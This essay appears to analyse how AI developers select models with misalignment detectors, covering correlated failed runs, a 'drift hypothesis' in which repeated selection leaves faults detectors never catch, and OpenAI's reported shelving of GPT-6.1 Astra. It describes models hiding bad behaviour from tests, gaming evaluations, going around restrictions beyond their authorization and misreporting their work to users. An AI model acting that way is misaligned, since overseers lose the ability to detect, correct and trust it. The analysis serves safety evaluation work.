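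Training on the test is more likely to improve a model's goals early on, if the model is still too weak to fake good behavior and its goals aren't fixed. Penalizing a capable model for failing may only teach it to hide bad behavior. Selecting models by a test can also lower the odds of getting an aligned one. If training rewards a model for confessing few mistakes, an aligned model that honestly reports its small errors may score below a misaligned one that never admits any. Both sides argue from hypothetical numbers, so their dispute helps identify what a developer needs to know but doesn't establish which method works better.

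### Runs that share a fault

The calculation with 5.6 attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. This is plausible for unrelated training ideas but not for reruns of one recipe, since a flaw in the recipe could affect every rerun.

Suppose 80 percent of recipes contain a fault that makes every run misaligned, and the other 20 percent are sound, but half of their runs go wrong by chance. A single run of a random recipe is still aligned 10 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.5), and the detector is still right 90 percent of the time. The table shows what a developer should expect from another run of a recipe whose earlier runs failed the test.

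| Failed runs of this recipe so far | Chance that the next run is aligned | Chance that it is aligned if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 6% | 37% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% |

Each failed run makes it more likely that the recipe is faulty, whereas a new recipe would start again from the first row. If the developer reruns one recipe until a run passes, the final model is aligned only 18 percent of the time, after an average of 8.4 runs. With a new recipe for each attempt, the final model is aligned 50 percent of the time, after an average of 5.6 runs.

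Switching recipes helps less if the recipes share a cause of failure, and recipes from one team often rest on the same assumptions. Suppose there is an even chance that none of the team's ideas work, and otherwise 20 percent of them do. A developer who tries new ideas until one passes will have an aligned model 35 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent they would get if each idea had the same average chance of working but succeeded or failed independently.

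When luck in training is the main cause of differences between models, retraining with a new seed is as good as changing the recipe and usually much cheaper. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, such luck accounted for about half the variation in how often models failed to refuse. But the study measured visible refusals, and luck may account for a very different share of the variation in hidden faults.

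The rejected runs are also evidence about the one the developer keeps. In the example, a run that passes after three others from the same recipe have failed has a 16 percent chance of being aligned. If all four runs pass, the recipe is almost certainly sound, and each run has an 89 percent chance of being aligned.

But that last figure holds only if the detector's errors vary at random from run to run. Suppose instead that the detector always misses the kind of misalignment produced by a tenth of the faulty recipes and always catches the rest. It still misses 10 percent of the models from faulty recipes. But when all four runs of a recipe pass, the chance that any one of them is aligned falls from 89 to 12 percent, because four passes now come more often from a faulty recipe that the detector always misses than from a sound one.

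### The drift hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's drift hypothesis extends this concern to many rounds of development. If developers keep selecting with the same detectors, the misaligned models that remain will be those the detectors can't recognize. Unlike genetic drift, this process depends on selection.

Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 50 are sound, 45 have a fault that the detector catches 90 percent of the time, and 5 have a fault that it never catches. Discarding the models it flags leaves few faulty ones, but raises the share of them with the fault it never catches. That share is 10 percent before testing, 53 percent after one round, and 92 percent after a second, independent round.

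The developer is nonetheless better off than before. The share of models with any fault has fallen from 50 percent to about 10 percent, and there are still ten sound models for every one with a hidden fault. Filtering a fixed set of models changes which faults remain, but it doesn't make hidden faults more common relative to sound models.

Hidden faults accumulate only if new ones appear and later models inherit them. If each generation in a lineage has a 2 percent chance of picking up a hidden fault and later training never removes it, about a third of such lineages will have one after 20 generations. A fault spreads much faster if it also raises the score that developers select for, as a habit of gaming tests might. For example, if models with the fault are twice as likely to be kept and each generation inherits it, the share of candidates with the fault will rise from 1 percent to 56 percent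 after seven rounds of selection.

Each of these assumptions can fail. Developers may add new detectors after an incident in real use, and these may easily find a fault that earlier tests missed. If a developer pretrains a new base model, it won't inherit the fault, though the new recipe may create it again. Further training may erase a habit that brings no reward. Choosing among four finished runs is a single round of selection, so slow accumulation hardly matters. The hypothesis is most worrying for a long-lived lineage whose developer has used the same few tests throughout.

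As a precaution, a developer can keep one detector in reserve and not use it to choose models. If failures become rarer on the regular detectors but not on the reserved one, the developer is probably selecting for models that pass the regular tests. Like a held-out set, the reserved detector stops being a reliable check once the developer acts on its results.

### Developers' own tests

A developer who never trains on a safety test can still fit a training recipe to it by keeping only the changes that improve the results. The results then overstate the improvement, as they do whenever changes are selected by their measured results.

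This makes a company's comparison of its own models hard for outsiders to interpret. OpenAI describes alignment improvements to GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, that range from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. It reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope, and that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

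With so many tasks, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the test questions. But if the company used similar simulations to decide which changes to keep, part of the improvement could be specific to those simulations. Evaluators can measure how much of it carries over by writing new tests after training is finished.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI rejected a finished model but apparently kept its lineage. On September 28, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its scope and authorization and in how it reported its work to users, according to a statement quoted in CBS News's *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

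Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor on alignment tests, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). It was less prone than earlier models to what Jain called laziness, a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and improving alignment. A model that persists through obstacles may also be more willing to go around a restriction, so selecting for persistence could favor models that exceed their authority.

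Reports differ slightly on whether OpenAI will reuse the base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will use it for future generations of GPT-6, while Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says only that the company hopes to. The quoted part of Jain's statement to CBS News does not mention the base model. Engadget adds that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior.

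Keeping the base model is reasonable if the fault arose in later training. Pretraining is expensive, and reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks could easily teach a model to keep going rather than ask permission. But if the base model contributed to the fault, training another model from it is more like repeating the failed run than making a fresh attempt, and a passed test will be weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an unrelated model.

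The planned repair, reinforcement learning that rewards a model for staying within its scope, trains the model on the same property that the tests measure. The next model may then pass because it respects its limits, or because it has learned what evaluators look for. The tests that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1 Astra will therefore be less informative about its successor, and the company needs new tests that differ from the training tasks.

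OpenAI could look for the source of the fault by giving a different base model the same later training, and the same base model different later training. If the fault comes from the later training, keeping the base model carries little extra risk. If it comes from the base model, the company would have to weigh the cost of a new pretraining run against the risk that further training hides the fault without removing it.
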